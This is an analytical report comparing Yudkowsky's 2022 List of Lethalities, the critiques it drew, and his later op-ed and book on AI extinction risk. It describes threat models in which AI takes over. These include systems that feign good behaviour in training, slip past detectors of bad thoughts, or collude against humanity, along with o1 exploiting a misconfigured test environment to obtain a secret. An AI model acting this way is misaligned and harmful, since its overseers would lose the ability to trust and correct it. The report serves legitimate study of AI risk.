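# The 2023 TIME op-ed and the 2025 book on AI extinction, and the earlier objections they inherited

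## The 2022 dispute over whether AI would kill everyone

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, the long computations that produce systems such as ChatGPT. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares made the same case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that everyone will die if anyone builds an AI far more capable than humanity with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky had already set out most of the argument in June 2022, in a post for other researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. Several of them wrote replies before the end of that summer, which contain many of the objections that critics later raised against the article and the book.

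Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it was renamed in 2013. Soares is its president. For years its researchers worked mainly on the theory of how an ideal artificial agent would reason. In one project they tried to describe mathematically an agent that would let people switch it off but would not try to cause the shutdown itself, and by Yudkowsky's own account they failed.

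A *superintelligence* is an AI that outperforms humanity as a whole at nearly every mental task. *Alignment* means making an AI pursue what its makers intend; a misaligned AI pursues something else. Alignment is difficult because engineers do not write a modern AI's aims into a program. Instead, they use an automatic procedure called gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in a network until its outputs score well on some measure. A good score is evidence that the system behaves as its makers want on the training cases, but much weaker evidence about what it is trying to achieve, if anything, or how it will act in new circumstances.

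The *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* are a series of barely edited chatroom logs in which Yudkowsky and Soares argued with researchers from other organisations, including Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. They argued about how hard alignment is, how fast AI will advance and what an aligned AI would have to do to make the world safe. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last of the logs. The main disagreements were still unresolved when Yudkowsky wrote his list.

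### The List of Lethalities

On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this community argues. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of mental work humans can. The post makes 43 numbered points. Yudkowsky explains that he had tried several times to write an orderly account of why AGI would kill everyone and had failed, partly because each reader wanted a different obvious point dealt with first. He published a "poorly organized list of individual rants" instead because he thought it marginally better than nothing. He wrote it for people who already accepted two older ideas, *orthogonality* (a very intelligent system can have almost any goal) and *instrumental convergence* (nearly every goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep itself running).

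He would settle for a powerful AGI that carries out one great engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require proof that an AI is safe or an exact match with human values. He also thinks the problem can be solved, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to a small change in the design of neural networks. For decades most networks used a fiddly function called the sigmoid inside each unit, until researchers found that a trivially simple one, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, worked much better. He thinks alignment may well have similarly simple, robust solutions, but he does not expect anyone to find them in time.

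In points 1 to 9, Yudkowsky builds an argument about strategy. He begins with the claim that AI can exceed human ability, citing DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. An AI far more capable than people could overpower them without already having an army or a factory. In his example, it persuades or bribes someone to assemble the first parts of a microscopic weapon. He therefore puts most weight on the *first critical try*, the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity. Alignment has to work by then, he argues, because nobody would be left to correct a failure.

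Yudkowsky argues that holding back from building dangerous AI would only delay it, because the necessary GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to as well. Building a harmless AI would not help, because it would not stop those five. He concludes that somebody must use an aligned AI for a *pivotal act*, a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", which he says he does not advocate and offers only as a rough measure of the power required. An AI with that much power could also kill everyone if its alignment failed.

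Points 10 to 36 concern the engineering. Developers cannot train an AI by letting it commit catastrophes and then penalising it, so they have to train it under safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thinks it will not carry over. His main evidence is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet the humans it produced invented contraception. He also argues that false beliefs lead to errors a system can learn from, so one that learns well will end up with roughly true beliefs, but a wrong goal that happens to earn good marks in training is not corrected in this way. Skill should therefore carry over to new situations more reliably than good intentions do.

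He thinks inspection won't solve the problem, because nobody can read the networks well enough to tell whether a system is plotting. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts, he argues, partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. An AI that understands its situation can also behave well just to appear safe. If developers set several superintelligences to watch one another, he expects the systems to make deals that leave humanity out.

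The last seven points are about people, and the tone, sarcastic from early on, turns bleak. Yudkowsky writes that the AI safety field "is not making real progress", that almost everyone in it picks problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He says that every plan he has seen fails on his first look at it. He also argues that reading the list cannot turn anyone into a core researcher, because what counts is the ability to have written it unprompted. He takes it as a bad sign for humanity that writing it fell to "one tired guy with health problems". He concedes that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction".

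The List of Lethalities is confident but contains few observations. Yudkowsky mentions AlphaZero, and he cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, against people who had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve that problem. He also cites human evolution, which he treats as the only known case of a blind optimising process producing general intelligence. The rest is reasoning about systems that did not exist in 2022. That is not a fault in itself if the danger would show up only once, but it left other researchers with little to check except the arguments.

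### What Christiano granted

Paul Christiano replied two weeks later, on 19 June. He ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, and had earlier worked on alignment at OpenAI. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) copies the form of the post it answers and, he admits, its rambling style. It lists 19 numbered agreements and 27 disagreements, and he says the disagreements are "mostly stated without argument".

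Christiano concedes a great deal in his points of agreement. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and he considers this much more likely than humans killing themselves off with destructive physical technology. He thinks such systems could plausibly come soon. There may be no warning that brings everyone to agree about the danger, and consensus may come only once AI already poses a meaningful existential risk every year. The takeover might be an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. He expects the world to change beyond recognition within years rather than decades of AI having a large impact, and possibly within months. He would not count on a sensible response even if everyone did agree. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a novel challenge of this size, and COVID-19 lowered his estimate.

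He also agrees with much of the technical case. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it. Training a system to earn a reward does not in general give it the aim of earning that reward, and a capable enough system with almost any aim would score well in training in order to keep its influence. He also thinks no current alignment plan has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision. He sees very little chance that humans would keep meaningful control of their future if someone were running incredibly powerful misaligned AIs on a server farm.

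Christiano therefore accepts that the risk is serious, but he disputes how the catastrophe would come about and how sure anyone can be of it. Many of his disagreements concern pace. He expects AI to improve gradually, with weaker systems helping on alignment research before any system could overpower humanity, and he rejects both the sudden leap and the pivotal act it would call for. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from failures that come before the first critical try. He calls natural selection a weak analogy for machine learning, and he finds Yudkowsky too pessimistic about understanding the insides of neural networks and about checking an AI's proposals. He also doubts that early AIs will be as alien, or as capable of conspiring, as Yudkowsky supposes.

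Two readers who commented under the List of Lethalities on the Effective Altruism Forum traced the dispute to one assumption, about how suddenly dangerous AI would emerge. One wrote that many alignment researchers expect plenty of early evidence and smaller disasters before AI could destroy the world, rather than a sudden jump from harmless AI, so the job is to oversee each generation of systems well. The other suggested that little disagreement would remain if people agreed on how fast AI will advance. But speed doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Christiano also denies that MIRI's failure to find an agent that would let itself be switched off shows that nobody can build one, and that objection would hold at any speed.

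Overall, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but asserts conclusions much stronger than his arguments support. He argues that if the last twenty years had borne out Yudkowsky's intuitions, they should help Yudkowsky predict the future better than people who lack them, and he offers to make predictions alongside him on any questions Yudkowsky thinks would show this. He also disputes that only Yudkowsky could have written such a list. ARC's own report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, roughly the problem of getting an AI to disclose what it knows, describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of which are not on Yudkowsky's list. But the unargued counter-assertions in Christiano's post are a weakness, because they show outsiders where two informed people disagree without giving them a way to choose between them.

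Two of Yudkowsky's partners in the 2021 dialogues backed Christiano in the comments. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky does not do the kind of reasoning that could justify his level of confidence. Yudkowsky had often said in their debate that he found his key ideas hard to explain, and Ngo took this as a sign that Yudkowsky did not understand them well enough to be so sure. Ngo still thought the intuitions valuable and urged people who share them to work them out in detail, for instance in toy models. Shah, of DeepMind, agreed with almost everything Christiano wrote and listed seven points on which he was unsure or saw things differently. One of these points led Christiano to withdraw his claim that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world.

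Another commenter had privately written down much the same objections when the list came out. Yudkowsky asked why the commenter had done so privately, and wondered whether people had worried about how others would react to their disagreement until Christiano voiced his.

### Grace's three premises

Christiano followed Yudkowsky's order, or lack of it. Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, went back to the underlying argument and rebuilt it from scratch. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which she published on 31 August ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), opens with an outline in three premises:

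1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be *goal-directed*, that is, to select actions for their expected effect on some outcome.
2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it.

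She gives the usual reasons for each. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable, training may produce them even if no one intends it, and a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make itself more consistent. Good goals are hard to specify, but it is easy to find one that is profitable for a time and ends in disaster, such as maximising a company's revenue. Even a developer who had a good goal would not know how to give it to a system.

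Grace describes two ways AI could take control. It might destroy humanity rapidly, through extraordinary abilities or a cycle of self-improvement, or it might gradually gather power and resources until humans no longer decide anything important. Since either would be enough, her version of the case doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's sudden leap, and someone who expects gradual change, as Christiano does, still has to answer it.

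The conclusion needs all three premises, so doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together only about 51 per cent. Grace looks for gaps in each premise. She objects that "goal-directedness" covers several different things, that only an extreme kind clearly brings a drive to control everything, and that nobody has measured how strong the pressures toward it are. On the premise that AI systems' goals would be bad, she suggests that their values might be close enough to human ones, that small errors might do little damage, and that many goals may be too short-term to motivate a takeover.

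After each gap she describes what the world might look like if the gap matters. For example, if useful AI does not need extreme goal-directedness, AI systems might direct traffic, trade shares and work to make Walmart profitable, forecasting and planning competently, with no visible urge to remake the universe for the sake of Walmart's profits. These sketches are useful because readers can compare them with what AI systems go on to do.

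Grace says that the gaps on her list may be fillable, that someone may have filled them in writings she has not read, and that she may herself think a given gap can probably be filled. A premise may also be true even if the argument for it has a gap.

### How DeepMind's alignment team voted

The nearest thing to a count of expert opinion came in August 2022, from inside DeepMind, which Google owns. Eight members of its alignment team gave their opinions of the points in the List of Lethalities, on a scale from agree to disagree. They spoke for themselves and not for the company. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist there, posted the results on 12 August, and they later went into Krakovna's collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). The team singled out nine points for the most agreement, four for the most disagreement and sixteen as the most controversial among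 its members. Set beside Christiano's post, the ratings follow a similar line on several central claims:

| Claim in the List of Lethalities | Christiano | DeepMind team |
|---|---|---|
| Human ability is no ceiling for AI (1) | Agrees | High agreement |
| A misaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2) | Agrees, but expects weaker AI to change the world first | High agreement |
| Training on a goal does not instil that goal (16) | Agrees | High agreement |
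| Accepting correction runs against the pursuit of goals (23) | Thinks MIRI's failure to find a formula proves little | High agreement |
| Many problems will not appear until AI is dangerous (13) | Disagrees | Split |
| AI will probably gain abilities in a fast burst (15) | Disagrees | Split |
| No plan that humans can check is strong enough to save the world (30) | Disagrees | Split |
| Someone must carry out a pivotal act (6) | Disagrees | High disagreement |
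| A world that survives would have a plan by now (42) | Disagrees | High disagreement |

The team accepted that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but its members objected to the idea of a pivotal act, in which a small group ends it through a single unilateral action. Some thought people could end it by cooperating, perhaps with help from AI of limited scope. The members' disagreements with one another stemmed from questions such as whether capabilities will increase smoothly, how powerful a system must be to make the world safe, and whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes good at advanced deception.

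Eight volunteers from one laboratory are a small sample, and some of them rated short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's own text. The team also noticed that people often agreed with a claim but disagreed about how much it added to the danger. One member, for instance, accepted that human ability is not an upper limit for AI but denied that progress would therefore come in a jump. The team concluded that it would have been better to rate each claim and its implications separately. Because the ratings didn't separate the two, raters could largely agree with the claims in the table and still be much less alarmed than Yudkowsky.

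In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna put the chance that AI causes extinction over the next 15 years at around 10 per cent. She based her view of the risk roughly 60 per cent on conceptual arguments and 40 per cent on empirical examples. Shah, who went on to head AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin that the arguments make catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a significant effort to avert it. However, he knew of no particularly compelling argument that it would happen by default.

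## What the op-ed and the book argue

On 29 March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) appeared in TIME the same day as the letter. Until that year he and MIRI had mostly addressed technical audiences. The op-ed, about 2,050 words long, was for a general audience, and MIRI later reported that it was TIME's highest-traffic page for a week.

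### The case against a six-month pause

Yudkowsky says he respects the people who signed the letter and thinks a six-month pause would be better than none. He did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter focused on AI that could compete with humans, but Yudkowsky thinks the danger begins once AI becomes smarter than people. He writes that nobody can calculate in advance where the important thresholds lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

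Yudkowsky expects that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He allows that people could survive, but says this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably something other than "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", his description of neural networks. Without those, he expects an AI that neither does what people want nor cares about them. It could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else.

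Yudkowsky argues that people would lose a conflict with a superhuman AI as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He adds that an AI confined to the internet could start building artificial life by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which already make proteins to order.

Yudkowsky repeats the claim from the List of Lethalities that humanity has to succeed on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. AI took more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, and he thinks making a superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that time, or about 30 years. By "safe" he means only that it does not kill literally everyone. If the work takes 30 years, a six-month pause would provide one sixtieth of the time needed.

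He also thinks no one has a plan for using the time. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, and he writes that DeepMind had "no plan at all". Members of DeepMind's alignment team had published a collection on threat models and plans in 2022, though they did not speak for the company. He says many researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because others would carry on without them. He therefore asks governments to impose an indefinite worldwide halt and to be willing to enforce it by military means.

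Yudkowsky leaves much of this unsupported. He gives a reason why the first failure would be final, but it doesn't show that researchers would learn too little from earlier, weaker systems, a claim Christiano had disputed nine months before. He says nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, but doesn't explain why training it to behave well wouldn't make it care. He leaves out the analogy with human evolution, his main evidence on this point in the List of Lethalities. He also treats the pursuit of goals as part of what a powerful AI is, calling the danger "intrinsic to the notion of powerful cognitive systems that optimize hard". Grace had asked whether useful AI systems would have to be like that.

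The 30-year estimate rests only on a comparison with the history of AI, which is a poor guide to how long a different problem will take. A commenter under one of MIRI's later strategy statements thought that researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By the commenter's rough count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and a field stuck on the wrong concepts can advance suddenly, as physics did when Einstein published special relativity after others had spent decades searching for the ether. The ten-year estimate is also a guess, but the case against a six-month pause does not depend on the full 30 years, since even five years would be ten times the length of the pause.

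### MIRI's turn to the public

In the List of Lethalities, Yudkowsky had dismissed holding back from building AI as a mere delay. Nine months later he asked governments to track AI chips and stop large training runs. MIRI explained the change in a strategy update of January 2024. It wrote that the obstacles to an international agreement had seemed so obvious that, until recently, it had placed more hope in aligned AI. It had since become less hopeful about finding a technical solution and more hopeful about persuading people.

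MIRI's confidence in its own research had been low for some time. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI had changed course before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong. Later, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

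MIRI cited the reception of the op-ed as evidence that the public would listen. It also cited a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. This shows that people were paying attention, but not that they were willing to halt an industry. MIRI admitted that it thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, though more likely than any other plan it knew of.

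MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the "new top priority", though some technical research continued. By December MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the new priorities. In a footnote to the January update, she wrote that research was still what MIRI did best. She thought that technical arguments, ideally grounded in experiments and addressed to regulators and laboratory decision-makers, were needed more than philosophical arguments addressed to the public.

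Another reader of the update thought it was risky to tell the public that alignment is hard. If the next few years brought apparent progress on alignment, real or not, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A commenter writing as one of MIRI's staff replied that Yudkowsky had also made other points in TIME and had not gone into exactly how hard he thinks the problem is. But the commenter's own support for government intervention depends heavily on the premise that researchers will not solve alignment in time. The op-ed therefore gives the least detail on a claim that at least one person at MIRI relies on to justify a halt.

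In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy whose stated aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It wanted above all to reach policymakers and their staff. It thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill their own children. It rejected advice to be more diplomatic. It did not expect to persuade most recognised AI experts, and did not think it had to. The plans included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out.

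*Book Review*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares MIRI with campaigners who prefer a moderate message. Alexander notes that both sides honestly believe what they say, and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations.

### The book in six steps

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and runs to 256 pages. The first six chapters make the basic case. Chapters 7 to 9 tell a story in which one AI takes over, and the rest of the book deals with the difficulty of the engineering and with what people should do. Chapter 1 argues that machines can become smarter than humans and that no practical ceiling stands in the way. From there the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

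1. Developers grow AIs rather than design them.
2. Training makes AIs want things.
3. What they want is not what their developers trained them to want.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence.
6. Therefore everyone must stop trying to build one.

The first premise is based on how gradient descent works. According to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 2*, a page of the online supplement, AIs made this way violate many assumptions people make about human inventions.

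In the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares mean that as AIs become more capable, they will behave as if they wanted things and will steer the world toward particular outcomes. They do not attribute humanlike passions to AIs.

For the third premise they return to human evolution. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the apparent helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope, he answered with the same analogy. Chapter 5 then argues that strange preferences would be deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a superintelligence to keep humans as trading partners or to leave them alone. On the podcast Soares said that people tend to die "as a side effect" when an AI that does not care about them uses the world's resources for its own ends.

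Chapter 6 covers the conflict itself, including how an AI inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technology. To support the fifth premise, the authors compare alignment to a space mission. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, in a review that shares the book's title, explains the comparison using the Mars Polar Lander, a probe that appears to have crashed on arrival in 1999. Engineers can only approximate landing conditions until the craft enters the Martian atmosphere, when they can no longer call it back. The authors think aligning superintelligence would be even harder.

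Grace's three premises correspond roughly to the second, third and fourth here. The fifth is needed to justify a complete halt, beyond showing that the danger is serious. If people could survive a failed attempt and learn from it, the first four premises would still be alarming, but they would be compatible with building slowly and correcting mistakes.

### The thesis and its qualifier

BroBible's *Scientists Warn 'Everyone, Everywhere' Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis. They claim that every person on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and an understanding of AI at all similar to today's.

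The thesis covers only superintelligence, so it doesn't apply to the chatbots on sale when the book came out. It also excludes superintelligence built by a quite different method, such as one that lets engineers specify its aims directly, or built after the science of alignment has advanced a long way. Yudkowsky and Soares do not oppose superintelligence as such. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, and that it wants people to build them once they know how to do so safely. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares both thought that humans should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather find ways to enhance human minds first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

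The qualifier "anything remotely like" is vague. Suppose a laboratory learned to read half of what goes on inside its networks. Its staff might say that their understanding no longer resembled that of 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares might say that it still did. If the laboratory then built a superintelligence and everyone survived, a defender of the thesis could decide afterwards that the thesis hadn't covered that case. The vagueness matters less to anyone deciding whether to go ahead with the methods of 2025, which the thesis covers on any reading.

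### What changed after the List of Lethalities

The table sets each step beside its counterpart in the List of Lethalities, with Yudkowsky's point numbers in brackets.

| Step in the book | List of Lethalities | Op-ed | Change from the List to the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers grow AIs | Nobody can read the networks (25); readers already know how training works | A phrase about inscrutable arrays | New: a chapter on training for lay readers |
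| 2. Training makes AIs want things | Largely taken for granted | Part of the idea of a powerful AI | New as a separate step |
| 3. They want the wrong things | Training on a goal does not instil it (16); skill carries over better than good intentions (21) | Asserted | Shortened: less technical argument, more reliance on analogy |
| 4. A superintelligence would win | Human ability is no ceiling (1); a superintelligence could take over (2) | Comparisons, and one route through made-to-order proteins | Kept, with a three-chapter story added |
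| 5. Humanity gets one attempt | Alignment must work on the first critical try (3) | Kept, in a few sentences | Kept, with engineering comparisons added |
| 6. Everyone must stop | Holding back only delays disaster (4) | Indefinite worldwide halt | New: reverses the List |
| None | Someone must carry out a pivotal act (6) | Absent | Missing |
| None | AI will probably gain abilities in a fast burst (15) | Absent | Missing as a separate step |

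Critics had strongly challenged both of the missing claims, but that may not be why the claims were dropped. MIRI said it changed strategy because it had become less hopeful about research and more hopeful about governments.

The argument does not need a pivotal act if governments can halt AI instead, but it may still need the fast burst. If AI improves gradually, people might learn enough from weaker systems to make the one attempt succeed, and the fifth premise would be much weaker. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, says that one of the questions Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle is what happens before the first superhuman AI.

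### Four verdicts on the 2022 objections

What became of each objection from 2022 falls under one of four verdicts:

- *Answered in the text*: Yudkowsky or Soares meets the objection in the op-ed or the book.
- *Answered outside it*: they or their colleagues meet it only in the online supplement or in a later reply.
- *Dropped*: they no longer make the disputed claim.
- *Unanswered*: no reply has come to light.

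A reply counts if it gives a reason that bears on the objection, rather than just repeating the disputed claim. The reason does not have to be good, so an objection can be answered and still be correct. If the authors reply in both the book and the supplement, the verdict is "answered in the text". "Unanswered" is the least secure of the four verdicts, because MIRI's staff have argued their case in many podcasts and comment threads, which may contain a reply this report missed.

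Yudkowsky and Soares were writing a popular book and had no duty to answer forum posts that most of its readers will never see. MIRI had planned from the start to put the complications online, so an answer that appears only in the online supplement is not a sign of evasion. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the supplement as background and detail that were not essential to the book. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5*, for example, contains their replies to a long list of hopes about how a superintelligence might benefit humanity, which they mention in the book but mostly do not discuss.

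But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the book stands on its own and covers "the entire core argument". Someone who reads only the book therefore needs an answer to any objection that would defeat one of the six steps. The communications strategy is another reason to expect them to answer the objections of 2022. MIRI wrote there that it wanted to keep arguing with very technical audiences as a way of "putting ourselves on trial", because only those audiences could hold MIRI to a high standard. Christiano, Grace and the DeepMind team belong to that group.

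## Whether training gives an AI goals nobody intended

The book claims that training makes AIs strongly goal-directed and that their goals will differ badly from what the developers intended. The argument for extinction depends on both claims being true of the same system, but either could be true without the other. A chatbot might develop strange preferences and do nothing to satisfy them, while a relentless planner might pursue exactly what its owner asked for.

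### How goal-directed a useful AI has to be

Grace begins with the most clearly defined kind of goal-directedness. A *utility maximiser* scores every possible outcome by a fixed rule, its utility function, and always takes the action it expects to score best. Under many such rules, a maximiser has some use for nearly every resource in the universe, so goals that sound harmless can lead to serious conflict. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A universe of red cubes would satisfy them both, but they will compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

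No real system is a utility maximiser, because working out the best action every time would take an impossible amount of computation. People and machines push toward outcomes with varying consistency, and Grace calls anything that does so a *pseudo-agent*. A thermostat is near one end of the range, and a system would be near the other if it kept a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire.

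She is most interested in *weak pseudo-agents*, which make some outcome much more likely but act less like maximisers than humans do. Her example is a robot that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough well-chosen rules, it could reliably tidy a house. It would not discover a strange new way to do this, because no part of it searches for one, and it would have no tendency to become more goal-directed over time.

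Companies want goal-directed AI because they can give it an objective and let it decide what steps to take, which saves them work. A weak pseudo-agent does some of this work, and a maximiser would do more. But Grace argues that if maximisers are as hard to use safely as Yudkowsky believes, companies have a reason not to buy them. Customers who cannot say exactly what they want would get unwelcome surprises long before any catastrophe. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects the market to settle on an intermediate level of goal-directedness. It would probably be higher than is good for society, since some of the side effects would fall on other people, but she sees no reason to think it would be very high.

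She also points out that arguments about "pressure" toward goal-directedness leave out how fast the pressure acts on a given system and how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster. Both are empirical questions, and without at least rough answers, nobody can tell whether a real pressure in the dangerous direction will lead to disaster within a particular time.

Grace also objects that a maximiser has reason to take over the world only if it cares enough about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. People often plan years ahead but seldom a hundred, so Grace suspects that companies would gain little by training AI to have very long-term goals. Training for short-term goals might still produce long-term ones by accident, but she knows of no clear reason to expect it.

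This objection also bears on Christiano's concession that an AI with almost any aim might behave well in training to keep its influence. An AI that cares only about its current task gains nothing from influence after training. But an AI with many drives might need only one long-term drive to have this motive, and a company that gives an AI a ten-year research project may create such a drive unintentionally. The objection therefore requires nearly every powerful system to have only short-term goals, including those built for long projects.

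### Chapter 3 and the older coherence arguments

Before the book, one common reason for expecting AI to be strongly goal-directed came from *coherence arguments*, which say that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. A trader could sell it an apple for its banana plus a small fee, then swap the apple for a pear and the pear for a banana, leaving it with the same banana and less money. An agent that noticed this would have a reason to make its preferences consistent, and, on the standard assumptions, an agent with fully consistent preferences behaves like a utility maximiser.

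Grace accepts that coherence arguments show some pressure toward maximisation, but doubts that a confused mind would reliably improve itself by responding to it. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it starts rating them equally. Now it rates bananas, oranges and pears the same, yet still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences have changed but remain inconsistent. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but she does not know, and the abstract argument cannot settle it.

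In chapter 3, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from training rather than from coherence arguments. They say that training an AI on many hard problems reinforces whatever inner habits lead to success, and that persistence helps with almost all of those problems. One of their examples is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a server to obtain a secret text, but the server had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured interface to the system running the test, started the server with an added command, and obtained the text that way. Nobody had trained o1 specifically to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to mean this kind of behaviour.

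This is a better argument than the one it replaces. It concerns a process that companies use, and it does not depend on an AI examining and repairing its own preferences. It also gives a reason to doubt that weak pseudo-agents will be enough. Fixed rules for tidying one house don't help when a server fails to start, and customers will pay for systems that can handle obstacles their makers did not foresee.

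Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein had made a related point in an October 2022 response to Grace. They thought developers would still have strong reasons to build goal-directed systems, because people would want AI to do hard tasks that call for such systems.

On this point, events have fit Yudkowsky's view better than Grace's. In one of the worlds she sketched in 2022, demand was mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies have since put much effort into building agents that pursue a task through many steps. However, the o1 example shows persistence within one task, not a lasting wish to reshape the world. An AI could work as hard as o1 on every job and not care what happens afterward. Chapter 3 makes strong goal-directedness within a task plausible, but it leaves Grace's question about time horizons open.

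### From sweet fruit to sucralose

The claim that AI will want the wrong things rests largely on the analogy with human evolution in the List of Lethalities. Natural selection kept the genes of ancestors who left more descendants and had no other criterion, so in that sense it is like a training process with a single score. It produced creatures with a taste for sweet food, a desire for sex and many other drives that tended to lead to descendants in the conditions of the time, but not creatures that care about leaving as many descendants as possible.

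While those conditions lasted, an observer could hardly have told the difference. Ancestors who looked for sweet fruit got the energy they needed to survive, and those who wanted sex had children. Then people became clever enough to change their surroundings. They invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and contraception, which separates sex from reproduction. They also worked out what natural selection had favoured, but knowing this did not change what they wanted. Few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can, although they could have many more children that way with little effort.

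In chapter 4, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI, with gradient descent in place of natural selection and the training score in place of the number of descendants. They argue that a trained AI will have a tangle of drives that led to good scores in training, and that once it is more capable and has more options, it will find its own equivalents of sucralose. Just as nobody looking at early humans could have predicted sucralose, they think nobody can predict what an AI will prefer. They describe the link between training and final goals as "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance", and suggest that training the same AI twice might produce different preferences.

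Humans establish that an optimising process can produce an intelligent creature whose goals differ from the criterion it was optimised for. But this is a single case, and natural selection had no foresight and no way to inspect its results. The relevance of this case to AI depends on how closely developers resemble natural selection.

### Breeding for friendliness

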